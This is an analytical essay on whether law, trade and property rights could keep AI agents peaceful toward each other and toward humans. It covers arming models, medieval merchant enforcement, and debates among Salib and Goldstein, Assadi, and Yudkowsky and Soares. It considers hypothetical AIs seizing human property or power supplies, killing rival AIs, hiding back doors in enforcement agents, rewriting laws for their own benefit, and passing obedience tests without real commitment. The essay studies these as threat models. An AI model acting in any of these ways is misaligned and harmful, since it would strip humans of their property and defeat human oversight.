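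The models need a contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on force into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. The usual one is

pᵢ = Gᵢᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ + … + G_Nᵐ)

where Gᵢ is what actor i spends on arms, N is the number of actors, and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. If one of two actors has twice the arms of the other, it gets two-thirds of the prize when m is 1, four-fifths when m is 2, and about 59 percent when m is one half.

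Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through the case of two producers, and the same method gives an answer for any number. Each of N actors has one unit of resources, spends G on arms and turns the remaining 1 − G into goods. All the goods go into a common pot, and the contest function divides it. When everyone arms equally, a little more arming raises an actor's share of the pot at the rate m(N − 1)/(N²G), and the pot holds N(1 − G). The cost is that the pot shrinks, and the actor bears 1/N of that loss. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

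G = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

With m = 1, two actors spend 50 percent of their resources on arms, and ten actors spend 90 percent.

Agents arm more heavily when there are more of them because each keeps a smaller share of what it produces. Suppose ten agents have 100 hours each and spend 50 on arms and 50 on work. The pot holds 500 hours' worth of goods, and each agent gets 50. If one agent moves an hour from work to arms, the pot falls to 499, but the agent's share rises from 10 to about 10.2 percent, so it gets 50.8. The others have the same incentive, and more arming stops benefiting an agent only when everyone spends 90 hours on it. By then the pot holds 100 and each agent gets 10. An agent that works an extra hour keeps only a tenth of what it makes, compared with half if there were two agents.

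Now suppose the law leaves only a small fraction s of what each agent makes open to seizure. With m = 1, the share of resources that goes to arms becomes s(N − 1)/N.

| Actors | All output open to seizure | Half open | A tenth open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% | 9.9% |

Cutting the number of actors from ten to two lowers arming from 90 percent to 50 percent. Keeping ten actors but protecting nine-tenths of their output lowers it to 9 percent. The model therefore supports the idea that law will keep AI agents peaceful, and counts against the idea that they will be peaceful because each is too small to profit from war. With this legal protection, each of the ten agents ends up with 91 hours' worth of goods instead of 10, so all would gain even if enforcement took 80 hours' worth from each. The model does not explain who would enforce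 the law or what would stop the enforcers from taking goods for themselves.

The model may also make matters look worse than they are. Actors that arm need not fight, since they could negotiate a division of the pot that gives each what its weapons would have won. In the model everyone can rob everyone else, but an agent within reach of only two others would be closer to the case of three actors, who spend 67 percent on arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe, even though the members then quarrel over the spoils. They also find that a single group of everyone is generally not the best arrangement if managing those quarrels takes a lot of resources.

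The decisiveness of arms, m, also matters a great deal. If m were 0.1 instead of 1, ten actors would spend 47 percent on arms and two would spend 9 percent. The value of m is hard to guess for AI agents that attack one another through software. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for any kind of conflict.

Skill at useful work does not protect an actor in such a world. Suppose two actors have equal resources and are equally good with weapons, but one is four times as productive as the other. The productive one gives up more by arming, so it puts 42 percent of its resources into arms while the other puts in 83 percent, and the less productive one takes two-thirds of everything they make. This might reassure humans who are less productive than AIs, if they could expect to remain as good at fighting. Among AI agents, the most productive would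 have the most to gain from secure property.

### When a longer future favours war

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a long future makes peace more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a long future can make war more attractive if war permanently changes the balance of power, because removing a threat may then take fewer resources than deterring it forever, as Powell pointed out.

Suppose two agents dispute 100 units of computing time a year. In an armed peace, each gets 50 units and spends 20 on arms, which leaves it 30. A war would destroy half of this year's 100 units. The winner would take the other 50 and, with no rival left, would have all 100 in every later year without spending anything on arms. The loser would get nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, war gives each agent an average of 5 units this year (25 minus the 20 spent on arms), compared with 30 in peace.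 In each later year, the averages are 50 from war and 30 from peace.

If the agents look only one year ahead, they would lose 25 and gain 20 by going to war, so they keep the peace. If they look two years ahead, the gain rises to 40 and both prefer to fight. They could do as well or better by disarming and taking 50 each, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed.

Trade changes the result if war would end the trade. If each agent gained 15 a year from trading with the other, war would leave an agent 40 worse off this year and only 5 better off in each later year, so it would have to look more than eight years ahead before it preferred to fight. If each gained more than 20 a year from trade, war would always leave an agent worse off. A longer future therefore favors peace if the yearly gain from trade is larger than the yearly gain from having no rival to arm against, and war if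 it is smaller. Salib and Goldstein leave out the resources used for arming, which is why a long future can only help peace in their game.

The example also assumes that a war destroys half of the year's computing time however heavily the two sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises existing models of conflict for this assumption, which makes a fistfight as destructive as a fight with tanks and missiles. If heavier arms made war more destructive, the agents with the largest arsenals would have the most to lose this year, which should make them slower to fight.

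It is also unclear whether a victory over an AI agent would last. A winner that deletes its rival's software and takes its hardware has no defeated population to control. But if the rival has hidden copies elsewhere, the winner still has to spend resources on defence, which removes the main reason for going to war.

### When trade raises spending on arms

Trade can also make a disputed resource more valuable and so more worth arming for. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of computing time in proportion to their arms, and no law assigns the time to either. Each has projects that can use up to 50 units, at a value of 1 per unit, and has no use for more. If neither arms, each gets 50 units and has no reason to take more.

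Then a market opens where outsiders will buy computing time at a price of 1 per unit, which makes every extra unit worth having. With m = 1, each agent spends 25 on arms and still ends up with 50 units, so its net gain is 25 instead of 50. The market makes both agents poorer even if neither sells anything. They gain from it only if the outside price is above 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise conclude that extra arming can cancel out the gains from trade, so parties with insecure property may sensibly restrict trade that they would welcome if their property were safe.

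The example does not refute the argument that trade deters war, because that argument concerns trade that a war would end. Here, outsiders will buy from whoever holds the computing time, so an AI agent that robs a competitor may keep all its own customers and gain the competitor's.

Filan also raised the worry that trade may strengthen the side that means to attack. An AI might receive processors as advance payment for a cure and use them to get better at making war. Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could let a moderately powerful AI buy or build enough that it no longer fears or needs humans. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

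Without such limits, Salib and Goldstein argue, granting rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise start immediately. They admit that humans might have some chance of winning the early war but none of winning the later one. That puts humans in the position of Fearon's declining side, which may prefer to fight while it still can. They reply that this danger arises in deals where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that trade avoids it. This is too optimistic, because trade gives the declining side more to lose by attacking but does not stop its decline.

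### Comparative advantage and the weaker party

The gains from trade have so far been assumed. When one party is better at everything, they come from comparative advantage. The party that gives up the least by doing a job has the comparative advantage in it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

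The same reasoning applies to an AI agent and a person. Suppose that in an hour the AI can produce 100 chip designs or service 10 servers, while the person can produce one design or service one server. For each server serviced, the AI gives up 10 designs and the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 5 designs per server, the AI comes out 5 designs ahead and the person 4. If the AI then becomes ten times better at design and no better at servicing, it gives up 100 designs for each server it services, so it has even more reason to hire someone. Salib and Goldstein infer that trade between humans and AIs could continue long after AIs are better at every task.

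Comparative advantage may give AI agents less reason to trade with each other than with people. Copies of the same model have the same relative abilities, so one copy would have no reason to hire another. They could still trade if they had learned different things or owned different resources, or if each got better at a job by specializing in it.

Comparative advantage implies that the weaker party can gain something from trade, but not that it can earn a living wage. If an AI steering a robot can service ten servers an hour at a total cost of $1, nobody will pay a person who services one server an hour more than 10 cents for that hour. Salib and Goldstein answer that hardware may stay scarce. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $500 in other work, an employer will pay the person up to $50. But AI agents could also help to build more hardware, and wages would fall as it became cheaper. Salib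 agreed with Filan that wages could end up too low to live on, and that a human's help might not be worth the effort an AI would spend explaining the job.

Whether an AI would trade or attack also depends on which resource it is short of. People do not need advanced chips to survive, so an AI that is short of chips can give them energy or medicine in exchange for work. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would rather do its own maintenance and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. They hope that very capable AIs would overcome their energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead.

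Comparative advantage makes trade better than no trade, but not necessarily better than theft. Suppose a person's work saves the AI 5 designs an hour, while the land and electricity that support the person could run enough hardware to produce 20. The AI would gain 15 more designs an hour from seizing those resources than from trading, so the person is safe only if seizure would also make the AI lose more than 15 an hour. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing the AI's losses with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs badly but, they think, most people only modestly. The threat would protect people through deterrence even if they had nothing to sell.

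Strong agents may not trade with weak ones at all. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a network of agents that all produce and consume. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others, and the money circulates until everyone's holdings settle. Each agent chooses the fractions that benefit it most in the long run.

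In the two-agent model, neither agent will buy from the other unless each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. This is because an agent keeps the money it spends on its own products. If the two agents spend everything on each other, each holds half of the money. Either could eventually hold all of it by switching to its own products, so trade must be at least twice as good per dollar to be worth continuing. Even then, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to trade.

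They then considered two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the humans buy nothing from each other. An AI never buys from humans because its own products give it more for its money. A human who bought from an AI would therefore never get the money back and would end up with none. The AIs may trade with each other and the humans among themselves, but the humans gain nothing from the AIs.

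This seems to contradict comparative advantage, but Cai and colleagues fix the benefit that a dollar buys from each seller and give each agent only one kind of product. In an ordinary market, humans who were running out of money would cut their prices until an AI found something worth buying. The result is therefore a poor guide to markets where prices can fall freely, but a better one where they can't fall far enough to attract buyers. Human wages are a plausible example, because people can't work for less than it costs to keep them alive.

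If AIs stopped buying from people, people could still work for one another as they do now, provided they kept their land and energy. But the AIs would then lose no trade by taking that land and energy. Two AI agents that still bought from each other would have a commercial reason to stay at peace, but not to spare the humans.

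## How property and law could hold without a ruler

Secure property greatly reduces spending on weapons in the arming model, but the model doesn't specify who would enforce the law that makes property secure. In human societies, the enforcer is usually a state that can overpower any of its subjects. A large group of AI agents of similar strength might have no such ruler. The agents would then have to enforce the law themselves, and each would need a reason to help punish violations that had not harmed it.

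Hadfield and Weingast, a legal scholar and a political scientist, reviewed the literature and found that most accounts of the rule of law simply assume something that makes people obey the law. Some assume a governing body that can punish offenders, and others assume that people naturally like fairness and obeying rules. Neither is safe to assume about AI agents.

### Merchants who punished cheats together

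The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents in distant ports and often could not practically sue an agent who kept the money. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1993 that the traders kept their agents honest with a collective boycott. The traders told one another by letter how agents had behaved, and none would hire an agent who had cheated another trader in the group.

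Greif explained why even merchants who had lost nothing would refuse to hire a cheat. Suppose an agent can steal 100 from his employer but would lose his job if he did, and he values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If another merchant would hire him next year, he will stay honest only for a wage of at least 100 a year. If nobody would ever hire him again, 10 a year is enough.

Suppose that each year one job in five ends through no one's fault. An agent with a clean record finds another employer straight away, but a known cheat never does. Any job the cheat gets is worth less to him, so a merchant must pay him 28 a year to keep him honest. A merchant he has never wronged saves 18 a year by hiring someone else, so each merchant shuns the cheat because the others do. This works only if news of cheating reaches everyone in the group and a cheat can't come back under a new name.

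Letters worked less well as trade spread and merchants dealt with more strangers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. Traders change partners, and their rule is to cheat any partner who broke the rule in the last round and deal honestly with everyone else. The offender must deal honestly while being cheated, and then everyone forgives him.

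Nobody gains by breaking the rule if

δ ≥ β/(1 + β) and δ ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β)

where δ is again the weight a trader gives to the next round. If cheating earns 2 and costs the victim 3, a δ of 0.25 is enough to keep an honest trader honest. But an offender will submit to punishment only if δ is at least 0.75. Submitting costs him 3 at once, while another round of cheating would put the loss off.

Traders who will never meet again can still trust each other if their future partners will know how they behaved. But keeping everyone informed about everyone else takes too much effort in a large community. Merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne, for example, often promised to deliver goods later and could be gone before anyone noticed a fraud. Milgrom and colleagues thought that the law merchant, a body of commercial rules applied by private judges, spread this information with less effort.

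In their model, a judge keeps the records. Traders pay to ask about a partner, and only those who have asked can bring a complaint. A cheat who loses the case pays damages even without police to force him, because future partners would learn of an unpaid judgment and refuse to deal honestly with him. But trade must be frequent and profitable enough to cover the cost of enquiries, evidence and hearings, and the judge must not extort too much by threatening to ruin honest traders' reputations.

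The Champagne fairs may have depended on rulers. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Edwards and Ogilvie have also disputed Greif's account of the Maghribi traders. The models show that a community could enforce its rules without a ruler, but the fairs are poor evidence that a large community ever did.

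### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Even with perfect records, actors can't punish a breach together if they disagree about what a breach is. Hadfield and Weingast built their 2012 model of legal order around this problem. In it, a seller deals with two buyers who don't care about each other. The seller can cut costs in ways a buyer may consider cheating, and each buyer judges this by private standards that the other can't easily work out.

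Suppose a seller with two buyers gains 15 by cheating one of them and loses 10 for each buyer who stays away for a round. If only the victim boycotts, the seller still comes out ahead, so the other buyer has to join, even though she loses 4 in trade. She joins because the victim would otherwise conclude that the arrangement had ended. If protection from cheating is worth 3 a round to her and the discount factor δ is 0.9, staying out of the boycott would save her 4 now but lose her future protection worth 27.

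For two buyers to deter a seller from cheating by threatening a joint boycott, an institution has to tell them both what counts as cheating. It could be a court, a guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no force of its own. Its rules must be general, impersonal and stable, because a buyer who boycotts today gives up trade in return for protection under the same rules later. It must also be open to new kinds of complaint, or buyers with unusual needs would gain nothing from taking part. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had legal order without central enforcement.

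| | Why someone unharmed joins in | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Greif's Maghribi traders | A known cheat demands more pay to stay honest. | News reaches the whole group, and cheats can't change their names. |
| The law merchant | Those who ignore an offence face punishment themselves. | Records and hearings are cheap, trade is frequent, and the judge is honest enough. |
| Hadfield and Weingast's buyers | Staying out would end their own protection. | Everyone accepts one stable account of what is wrong, and the punishment needs everyone's help. |

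AI agents could probably keep and search records more easily than medieval merchants, but identifying offenders may be harder. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, points out that AI systems can be copied, split, merged or run as many instances, and that where one agent ends and another begins is an open problem. If an agent can restart under a new name, others can't use its record to judge it. It would help to hold all copies of a system liable together, as Hanson expects will happen with em clans.

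Legal penalties also deter offenders only if they have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening today's AI systems with legal penalties would achieve little, since a misaligned system already expects its owner to delete or retrain it. An AI with money and contracts could pay a small fine for a small offence, or lose its licence to do certain work for a larger one.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, two buyers protect each other because neither can deter the seller alone. If a third buyer arrived whose purchases mattered little to the seller, the first two could deter the seller without her, and they would have no reason in the model to boycott the seller on her behalf. Humans could end up in the third buyer's position if AI agents no longer needed their work, purchases or help in punishing anyone.

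### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks humans would be safe even then. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property. In an interview with Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he limited this proposal to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to another, which in his view excluded the models of the time. He argued that if a group of AIs robbed humans, every other AI would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. AIs that feared this would work and invest less, so even the robbers would find less to buy.

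Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AIs to want something from humans, but in Assadi's version humans can be idle owners living on rents and dividends. Assadi reached much the same conclusion as Hanson did with his retirement analogy, and spelled out why AIs would leave humans' property alone.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they don't partly out of affection, but mainly because nobody could trust in property afterwards. Filan replied that the Alaskans would put up a fight, and that he could see an Alaskan as someone in much the same position as himself, while an AI might not see a human that way.

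Assadi also points to War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. A world war and a civil war account for some of this. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people whose work kept the economy going, and peasants who expected to lose their grain had little reason to grow it. Robbing people who no longer work would reduce output only if it made the AIs that did the work afraid.

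Suppose each AI discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and the AIs would divide all human property among themselves in proportion to what each already owned. Robbing humans would stop being worthwhile once it raised each AI's yearly risk of losing everything by enough to outweigh the gain.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Increase in each AI's property | Added yearly risk that cancels the gain |
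|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 100% | 5 percentage points |
| 90% | 900% | 45 percentage points |

If humans own a tenth of everything, even a slight fear among AIs of being robbed next is enough to protect humans, and AIs that discount the future at only 1 percent a year need a fifth as much fear. If humans own nine-tenths, the fear would have to be extreme. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property because they will earn more and invest it, which would put humans near the top row of the table. But AIs own nothing now, so the argument is weakest early on, when AIs may already be powerful and humans still own nearly everything. The table leaves out damage from the robbery and the fall in output, both of which would make robbery less attractive.

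Assadi also argues that property doesn't depend on uniquely human values. Hunter-gatherer bands typically made skilled hunters share their kills, and might ridicule, ostracise or eventually murder one who refused. If humans lived that way for most of their history, he reasons, respect for property must come from the benefits of coordinating on it, and AIs could get the same benefits. The example also shows that groups can settle on very different rules and enforce them just as firmly. AIs would need some shared rule about who owns what, but that rule wouldn't have to cover humans.

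### Conquests that spared property and conquests that did not

Critics of Assadi's view often cite the conquest of less advanced societies. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols are said to have planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the population instead. The conquered people in these cases farmed, paid taxes or helped to govern, which gave the conquerors a reason for restraint that idle humans could not give AIs.

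In Assadi's account of the Cherokee removal, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to farm more intensively. They would then need much less land, and the United States could acquire the rest through sales that Assadi describes as semi-coerced. The Cherokees did adopt modern farming and a government modelled partly on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and expelled them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was unjust and also had bad consequences, because other nations then had good reason not to trust American offers and the Indian Wars grew worse.

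That is a real harm, but it differs from the collapse his argument predicts. White Americans did not conclude from the removal that their own farms would be next, and the market in land carried on. The United States had a rule that protected insiders and exposed outsiders, and it remained stable among the insiders. Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers economically rational, offers humans limited comfort too, because it would have left the Cherokees with perhaps a tenth of their land.

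He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the expropriators. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. When the British arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in a brief colonial war, and the government moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where nearly all died.

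Assadi notes that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He therefore expects AIs to be most dangerous if a powerful and clearly separate AI society meets humans suddenly. If many kinds of AI develop gradually inside human firms and markets, he thinks the relationship will be more like that between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man could not understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but his ice cream is safe because both trade under the same law.

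### Could AIs protect only each other?

Assadi names three arrangements that AIs might prefer to a law covering everyone. One is rule by a single dominant AI, which would not need markets or have to worry about alarming others. An AI could become dominant this way if AI research sped itself up. Economists describe this speed-up with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that r was above 1 in recent AI research. But past progress had also relied on more chips and data, which could not grow as fast during such a speed-up, so he put the chance of one happening at 5 to 10 percent.

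He also noted that models at the time could solve mathematical olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight, and inferred that AIs would have to work alongside people for a long while. AI agents have since become much more capable, so this unevenness is now weaker evidence for a slow transition.

AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they could rob humans together and immediately agree on new rules. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. Two AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

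The last arrangement is a rule that protects AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi doubts that AIs would choose a dividing line between AIs and humans over many others, since coalitions of particular humans and AIs seem at least as natural. He thinks denying AIs rights would make them more likely to draw it, because slaves who rebelled often treated all free people as the enemy. In 1804, for example, Haiti's first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

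Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to settle on this last rule, unless a single AI takes over first. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything humans own, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without anyone concluding that he will rob his neighbours. AIs would also have a strong motive to agree on this, because otherwise they would have to keep pretending that much slower and weaker creatures own most of the Earth.

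Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world in which humans keep their property to a city whose laws give most of the wealth and all the big decisions to mice. They can't say when or how the city's people would take over, but they are confident the arrangement would not last. They add that AIs might be able to tell whether an AI that robs humans would also rob AIs, by inspecting its mind or by redesigning themselves so that others could check, but humans could not take part in such checks.

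In reply to the comparison with animals, Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people would hire them to clean pipes, as Katja Grace has suggested. Humans can understand offers, and they already belong to the property system that AIs would join. Assadi also notes that animals don't observe any rule against killing that humans could share. Filan objects that people eat pigs without worrying that stronger beings will follow their example. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about AI succeeding them, whereas every AI will know that newer AIs are coming.

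That knowledge is central to his case. He imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, from least to most able. Once humans have stopped working, the A's are the weakest workers left. If the B's and C's rob humans for being useless, the A's can foresee becoming useless too, with only their savings left. If AIs keep improving, the B's and eventually the C's face the same prospect.

Filan then supposed that the best AIs, 60 percent of the workforce, could never become obsolete. Assadi thought they might still hold back from seizing property, because the other 40 percent would fear for their own and might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the rest and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi replied that the victims could destroy their data centre first. Assadi added that small, cheap models might always be better suited to simple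 work, in which case the winners would have to rebuild them.

### The premise that decides it

Both sides accept that AIs would want secure property. They disagree about what precedent the other AIs would think robbing humans sets. If the precedent is "owners who can no longer work may be robbed", nearly every AI has reason to object. If it is "humans may be robbed", an AI that expects to become obsolete has nothing to fear, because it will never become human. Assadi's argument succeeds only if AIs can't all trust that a rule protecting only AIs' property would last.

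Such lines have held among humans, as in slave-owning societies and after the Cherokee removal. But they mostly followed visible differences between groups that lived largely apart. Shared ownership could blur the line between humans and AIs. If people and AIs both owned shares in the same data centres and held the same bonds, AIs could not cancel the human claims without deciding which claims counted as human, including those of emulations, people with AI implants and trusts that AIs managed for people. Each hard case would give some AI a reason to worry about its own status.

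This protection would weaken if AIs could inspect one another's minds. If an AI could prove that it would rob humans but never other AIs, the other AIs would no longer fear being next. Assadi's answer relies on today's neural networks being opaque, and better tools or different designs could change that.

Property rights among a large population of AIs would also have to survive occasional theft. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to expropriate someone, after which others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 39 percent among a hundred such AIs and 99 percent among a thousand. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Human property would then be safe only if AIs also punished thefts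 from humans, which again depends on which rule they were following.

Kulveit raises a broader doubt about economists' forecasts of life after human-level AI, because most of their models assume that property rights exist and that somebody enforces them. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right holds only because the state can detect violations and is able and willing to stop them by force. Totalitarian and colonial governments have shown that "private property depends on power" even among humans. A model that assumes secure property can predict how rich human shareholders will become, but it provides no evidence that they will keep their shares.

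Assadi avoids this mistake because he argues for secure property instead of assuming it. But Kulveit's point is relevant to who enforces property rights. If AIs run the land registry, the courts and the army, they can move human property to new owners without an open war, and perhaps without frightening other AIs very much.

Kulveit also warns about arguments that rest on many assumptions. If ten crucial assumptions are independent and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. Assadi's argument needs at least four assumptions: AI does not advance too suddenly, AIs differ in ability, newer AIs keep displacing older ones, and few AIs actively hate humans. If these are also independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 41 percent. If one failed, humans might still survive, because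 AIs might spare people out of goodwill, and Assadi expects the first powerful AIs to be fairly easy to align. He puts the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at roughly 5 to 10 percent with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

Salib and Goldstein also consider a more basic objection, that law doesn't matter at all. Realists in international relations hold that states obey international law only when they wish to, since nobody can force them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that close-knit neighbours settle disputes through custom and reputation, with little help from law. On this view, AIs would have contracts and property whenever these were useful, whatever the law said.

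Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers do not live in anarchy. Few judges would enforce a contract for an AI that the law treats as a company's property, even if enforcing it might seem sensible. Custom works for neighbours who meet repeatedly, but an AI economy would consist largely of deals between strangers. This is a good answer while humans still run the courts. After that, it needs something like Assadi's argument, and they concede that private rights will do little good once humans have no comparative advantage left.

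### The law that AI agents would inherit

As of late 2026, companies and individuals own AI systems, and the systems have no rights or duties. An AI agent can arrange a purchase or cause an injury, but it can't own what it bought, sue the seller or owe damages to the victim. California and New York laws on advanced AI mention models doing things that would count as murder, extortion or theft if a human did them, but they place the duties on developers.

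AI agents can't legally own property today, and some American states have moved to keep it that way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws against treating AI as a legal person, and Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 to stop AI systems from owning property. Because today's AI agents have no savings to protect, Assadi's argument doesn't apply to them. Fear of expropriation can restrain only the people and companies that own them.

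AI agents are nevertheless taking on legal roles. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) first describes them as subjects of law. Agents that collect data and write an investor pitch for a founder may break a website's terms or commit fraud, whether or not a court can hold the agents responsible. Agents will also become consumers of law as they negotiate licences and sign contracts. They can't go to court in their own name, but websites already let them hire humans.

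Agents have also begun to make and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft an ordinance in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some American federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt warns that an agent that helps to write or enforce the rules on cryptocurrency, for example, might be tempted to relax them to make its own transactions easier.

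Inherited law might therefore last but lose much of its content. AI agents could rewrite rules faster than people can learn them, reason about them in ways people can't follow, or set standards of care that no human can meet. Rapid rule changes could also weaken law among the agents. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, actors help punish a breach because they expect the same rules to protect them later, and they would have little reason to expect this if the rules changed every hour.

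Kolt also expects most legal agents to be built on a handful of base models, so a bias in one model could spread through legislation, court rulings and enforcement. Shared models would make it easier for agents to agree on what counts as a breach, but also easier for all of them to stop treating theft from humans as a breach.

Penalties may not be enough to prevent this. Kolt doubts that developers will want to build agents that can forfeit their earnings, that humans could disable agents much more capable than themselves, or that the threat would deter agents whose motives differ from ours. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggests an alternative. He thought that people in a healthy legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct and don't obey only to avoid punishment. Agents built that way might respect human property even when nobody could force them to. Kolt considers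 it an open question whether anyone can build such agents, since a system may learn to pass tests of obedience without having the commitment the tests were meant to detect.

Humans could also lose their property under a law that still protected it in name. Suppose AI legislators replaced most taxes with a tax on land, based on what the most productive user would pay. A flat that could hold several hundred racks of servers might then cost more in tax each year than its owner had ever earned. People with shares in the growing AI economy might be able to pay, but someone who owned only the flat would have to leave it.

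## Statistics on trade and war between pairs of states

States are armed, they trade with one another, and no court can force them to keep the peace. Their history is therefore the largest body of evidence on whether trade prevents war when law does not. Most researchers who use this evidence compare pairs of states, which they call dyads. Each pair in each year is one observation, so France and Germany in 1910 and in 1911 count as two observations.

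For each observation, researchers note how much the two states traded and whether they had a militarized dispute, meaning a display of force, a use of force or a war. The Correlates of War project, which keeps most of the records, calls a dispute a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) calculated how often disputes occurred in an average year between 1816 and 2014.

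| | All 18,336 pairs | 526 pairs less than 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Display of force | 0.018% | 0.261% |
| Use of force | 0.104% | 1.462% |
| War | 0.020% | 0.163% |
| Any of these | 0.142% | 1.886% |

States have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815. That is too few for most statistical purposes, so studies usually count all disputes, including those in which nobody fired a shot. A finding that trade reduces disputes may therefore be more about naval displays and border incidents than about war.

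Researchers then fit a formula such as

log(q / (1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + …

where q is a pair's chance of a dispute in a given year, T is its trade and D is the distance between the two states. The remaining terms cover things like alliances, military power and how democratic the governments are. If b₁ is negative, pairs that trade more have fewer disputes than otherwise similar pairs. For example, if T is trade as a percentage of national income and b₁ is −0.7, each extra percentage point of trade halves the odds of a dispute. If trade also halved the yearly risk of war between nearby states, their chance of fighting at least one war in fifty years would fall from about 8 percent to 4 percent.

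Dividing a pair's trade by national income gives two numbers, one for each country. If two countries trade $10 billion a year and their incomes are $100 billion and $2,000 billion, the trade equals 10 percent of the first country's income and 0.5 percent of the second's. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett used the lower number, on the theory that the country with less to lose is more likely to start a fight.

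### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. They found no relationship between trade and peace when they included all pairs, but trade was associated with peace among "politically relevant" pairs, which are neighbours and pairs that include a major power.

Bolivia and Nepal trade very little and never fight, but they would not fight if they traded a lot either, because neither could get an army to the other. Thousands of such pairs make low trade look peaceful, which is a good reason to study neighbours and major powers separately. But a result for neighbours and major powers may not hold for other states, and the effect of trade may appear or disappear depending on which pairs are included.

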